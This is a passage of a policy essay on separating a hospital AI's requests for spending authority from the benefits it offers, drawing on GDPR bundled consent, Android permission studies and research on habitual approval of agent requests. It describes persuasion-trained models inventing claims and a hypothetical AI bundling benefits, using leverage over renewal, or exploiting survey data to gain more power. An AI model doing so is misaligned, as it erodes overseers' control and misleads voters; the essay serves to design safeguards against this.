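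This works only if the power clause has to be on the list. An AI that could choose what to propose and was scored only on approval would drop the clause and win 90% with the guarantee alone. The operator might insist on the clause, or the AI might add it because wider access would help it meet another target, such as shorter waits.

Training an AI for approval can have unintended side effects. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, rewarding them almost entirely for how far they moved a simulated juror towards conviction. With a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument also tended to work, but the reward did not distinguish them from invention. Combining guidance on acceptable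 methods with penalties for bad ones gave better results.

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found a similar pattern in models trained to win sales, votes or attention. Small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception. Neither experiment tested whether a model would learn to combine measures in one ballot question. Bundling does not require a false statement, so penalties for deception might not discourage it.

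## How could a request for AI authority be kept separate from the benefits?

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts a similar kind of bundling. If a company provides a service only to people who let it use their data for something else, their consent may not be valid. Officials could apply the same reasoning when an AI offers shorter hospital waits together with a request for more authority.

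### The EU's rule on bundled consent

Under the GDPR, a company may use personal data if the person freely consents. Article 7(4) requires anyone judging whether consent was free to take "utmost account" of whether a service depends on consent to data use that the service does not need. Recital 43, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, adds a presumption that such consent was not free. The same presumption applies when a company asks for a single consent to several uses that it should have separated.

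The European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, explains the rule through examples in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). In one, a photo-editing app works only for users who switch on location tracking and accept targeted advertising. Their consent is invalid because the app could edit photos without either. In another, a retailer wants to email offers to customers and share their details with sister companies, so it has to ask for consent to each separately.

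The company has to prove that consent was free. It can do this by offering an equivalent service without the extra data use, but a competitor's service doesn't count. People must also be able to withdraw consent without losing out. If an app works less well after a user withdraws access to a motion sensor that the app never needed, the original consent was invalid. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a plain-language summary, repeats that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

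Meta, Facebook's owner, collected data about users from its other services and from outside websites, and linked the data to their Facebook accounts. In 2019, Germany's competition authority found that users had not validly consented. Meta could still have used the data if its contract with users required this. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's highest court held that this exception applies only if the data use is "objectively indispensable" to the service.

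The company has to show that no workable, less intrusive alternative to the data use exists, even if the use is helpful or the contract mentions it. The CJEU assesses services separately if they can operate separately. Personalised content was useful to Facebook's users, but the judges thought Meta could offer the network without it, and they left the final finding to the German court.

### Applying the test to an AI's powers

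The GDPR covers personal data, so it would not stop a city from giving an AI control over spending. But a city could adopt the same test for its own ballot questions. In the hospital example, letting the AI pay staffing agencies directly is useful but not indispensable, because it is worth 10 points to the deciding resident, while having the AI recommend payments for an official to approve is worth 9.

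Unlike Cooter and Gilbert's test, which relies on voters' preferences, the court's test covers alternatives nobody has built yet, so the AI could not make a power necessary simply by designing the service around it.

One limit is that the alternative may cost money. Kuenzler notes in *Meta's peculiar acumen* that the ruling lets a dominant platform charge an appropriate fee for a version that does not process the user's data. A city might similarly charge residents for having an official approve payments instead of the AI. That is fair if the charge covers the official's wages, but a much higher charge would penalise residents for refusing the AI's request.

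Data consent is also an individual choice, but everyone in a city lives under the same budget, so a vote is a better way to decide on spending power. A vote may also be better for some access to patient records, because Recital 43 casts doubt on consent given to public authorities. Patients who depend on a public hospital may not feel free to refuse its AI. The EDPB does accept consent to optional extras, such as a city's email updates about roadworks.

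### What happened when phones separated permissions

Android phones offer earlier evidence of what happens when people can answer requests separately. Before 2015, an app listed all the permissions it requested on one screen, and the user had to accept them all or cancel the installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues studied this system in *Android Permissions* (2012) by surveying 308 users online and interviewing 25 in a laboratory.

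In both the survey and the laboratory study, only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory, 42% did not know permissions existed, and only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. But the single list did not stop everyone from refusing, since a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions.

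Android 6.0, released in 2015, required apps to ask for each sensitive permission when they first needed it. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 Americans for six weeks after the change. The participants accepted 84% of requests overall, and refused 10% of calendar requests and 23% of microphone requests. Under the old system, they could have refused a permission only by giving up the app.

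Even with separate questions, people were uncomfortable with about 10% of the permissions they granted at the time they granted them. When researchers asked at the end of the study about specific kinds of access that apps already had, participants were not at all comfortable with 29% of them. Some of these permissions dated from before the study, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that people had changed their minds.

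In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (2021), Cao, Xia and colleagues recorded about 36,000 app permission decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and territories. People were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they had not expected. They refused 15.4% of requests without an explanation and 7.1% of those with one. The lower refusal rate does not show that explanations led to better decisions, because the app's developer usually writes them, and Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which a significant proportion of the stated reasons were wrong.

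### Approving an AI agent's requests out of habit

An AI agent may ask for permission many times in an hour, whereas a phone app asks once or twice. *Let the Agent Do It?* includes a survey of 107 software practitioners about such requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. About a third had become less careful over time. Respondents were more attentive to risky requests, and 77% said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write or delete files or gain higher privileges.

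People may overestimate how carefully they read. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

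Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, and the testers were not risking their own files. Even so, the decline within sessions is what you would expect if approval becomes a habit.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that setting rules in advance was not a better approach. In the experiment, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

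| How participants gave permission | Average requests per person | Unauthorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| They approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| They set their own rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants in the last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant asked, and then they usually agreed. They had approved 133 of the 148 unauthorised actions that went ahead. The "never" rules blocked 31 such actions without asking again.

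Yan recruited some of the last group later, without random assignment, and nothing real was at stake. The number of questions alone may not be to blame, since the people in this experiment who answered the most questions also blocked the most. Eighteen requests may be few enough to consider properly, but the testers in Anthropic's study became much less careful after fifty.

### A procedure for the city

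These findings suggest five steps for a city that is considering more authority for its hospital AI:

1. **List each new authority.** City staff compare what the AI can do now with what it could do under the plan, including any access that comes with its software accounts. Each entry states the action, the limit and the purpose, such as paying agencies for nurses, up to £1 million a year. A general request to "use patient data" would be too broad. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes the responses of the 203 Americans surveyed for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, who would often share the same data with one app for one purpose but not with another.
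2. **Ask whether the benefit is possible without it.** The AI's operator has to prove that it isn't. The city can check by running a trial in which an official approves the payments.
3. **Have someone other than the AI draft the questions.** The city's election office writes both the questions and the official explanation. It does not use the AI that would gain the authority, or another system from the same operator.
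4. **Vote on the authority separately.** The shorter waits go ahead even if residents refuse the spending power. The answer also has to settle the matter. If residents only agree that the AI may ask someone each time, the real decision passes to an official who may soon approve requests out of habit.
5. **Make the grant expire.** The power ends on a fixed date that neither the AI nor its operator can change, and renewal requires another vote. Until then, the city keeps enough staff to approve payments without the AI. If it let them go, refusing renewal would mean longer waits, and the AI could ask for more in return for preventing them.

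As before, each £1 million of spending power costs the deciding resident 2 points.

| What residents approve | Value of shorter waits | Cost of the power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single package with £4 million of spending power | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Shorter waits, with an official approving payments | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Shorter waits and £1 million of spending power | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The resident accepts the package in a single vote because 2 points are better than none. With separate questions, the resident votes for the shorter waits and against the spending power, and ends up with 9 points.

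The result changes if no official can approve payments at night, as in the earlier example of the ward short of nurses. The resident then gains 8 points if the AI can spend £1 million and only 5 if it can't, and so votes yes to that amount and no to any more. The procedure can therefore give the AI authority when that authority is useful enough.

The city might also pay an official to be on call at night. If this raised the value of the service back to 9 and cost the resident half a point in tax, it would be slightly better than giving the AI the power. If it cost 2 points, giving the AI the power would be better. Whether an alternative is "workable" therefore depends partly on how much residents are willing to pay to keep a person in charge, which engineers can't decide for them.

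### What separate questions cost

The procedure would put more questions on the ballot, and voters might give less thought to each. A city could reserve the ballot for major powers, such as spending money, overruling staff or changing the AI's own permissions, and let officials decide on minor ones. But an AI could then divide a major power into several minor requests. To prevent this, officials would have to consider each request together with the powers they had already granted.

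Grouping related powers would also shorten the ballot, and people may think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its programming agent proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests, though they may also reject a plan because it would produce poor software rather than because it is dangerous. But a group of powers is still a package, so it should not include any power that residents might reasonably want to refuse on its own.

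Separate votes can also give inconsistent results when measures depend on each other. Residents might approve the spending power but reject the audits meant to control it, as in the earlier example of emergency powers without oversight. The election office could prevent this by writing the audits into the question on spending power. If part of the service cannot run without a power, one question can cover both, provided it grants only as much power as that part needs. For the night-time nurses, that would mean one limited budget and no control over other hospital spending.

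The trial and the expiry date also have drawbacks. A trial delays a benefit that patients may need now. An expiry date makes it harder to sign long contracts with staffing agencies, and the city has to keep paying people whose work the AI could do.

### Using AI to test whether voters see a link

AI could reduce some of these drawbacks by making it cheaper to find out which measures residents consider connected. An AI interviewer could tell half of a random sample that the shorter waits will go ahead and the other half that they won't, then ask everyone whether they support the spending power. With 500 people in each half, chance alone could produce a difference in support of about 6 percentage points, so only a larger difference would be good evidence that residents link the two measures.

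Similar support for the power with and without the shorter waits would not prove that voters see the measures as separate. If 10 people in every 100 want the power only with the shorter waits and another 10 want it only without them, the two groups cancel out. The interviewer should also ask some people about both situations, and could then describe the version in which an official approves payments and repeat the question. If people no longer link the measures, they had connected them only because they did not know about the alternative.

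Researchers could also test draft questions on simulated residents. *PrivacySIM* evaluates how well language models simulate people's privacy choices. A city should use such simulations only to find confusing wording, and should ask real residents about their preferences.

The AI requesting the authority should not run these interviews or see the results before the ballot questions are final. Interviews that show whether residents connect the two measures can also show how much they want the benefit, and the AI could use this to ask for more spending power.
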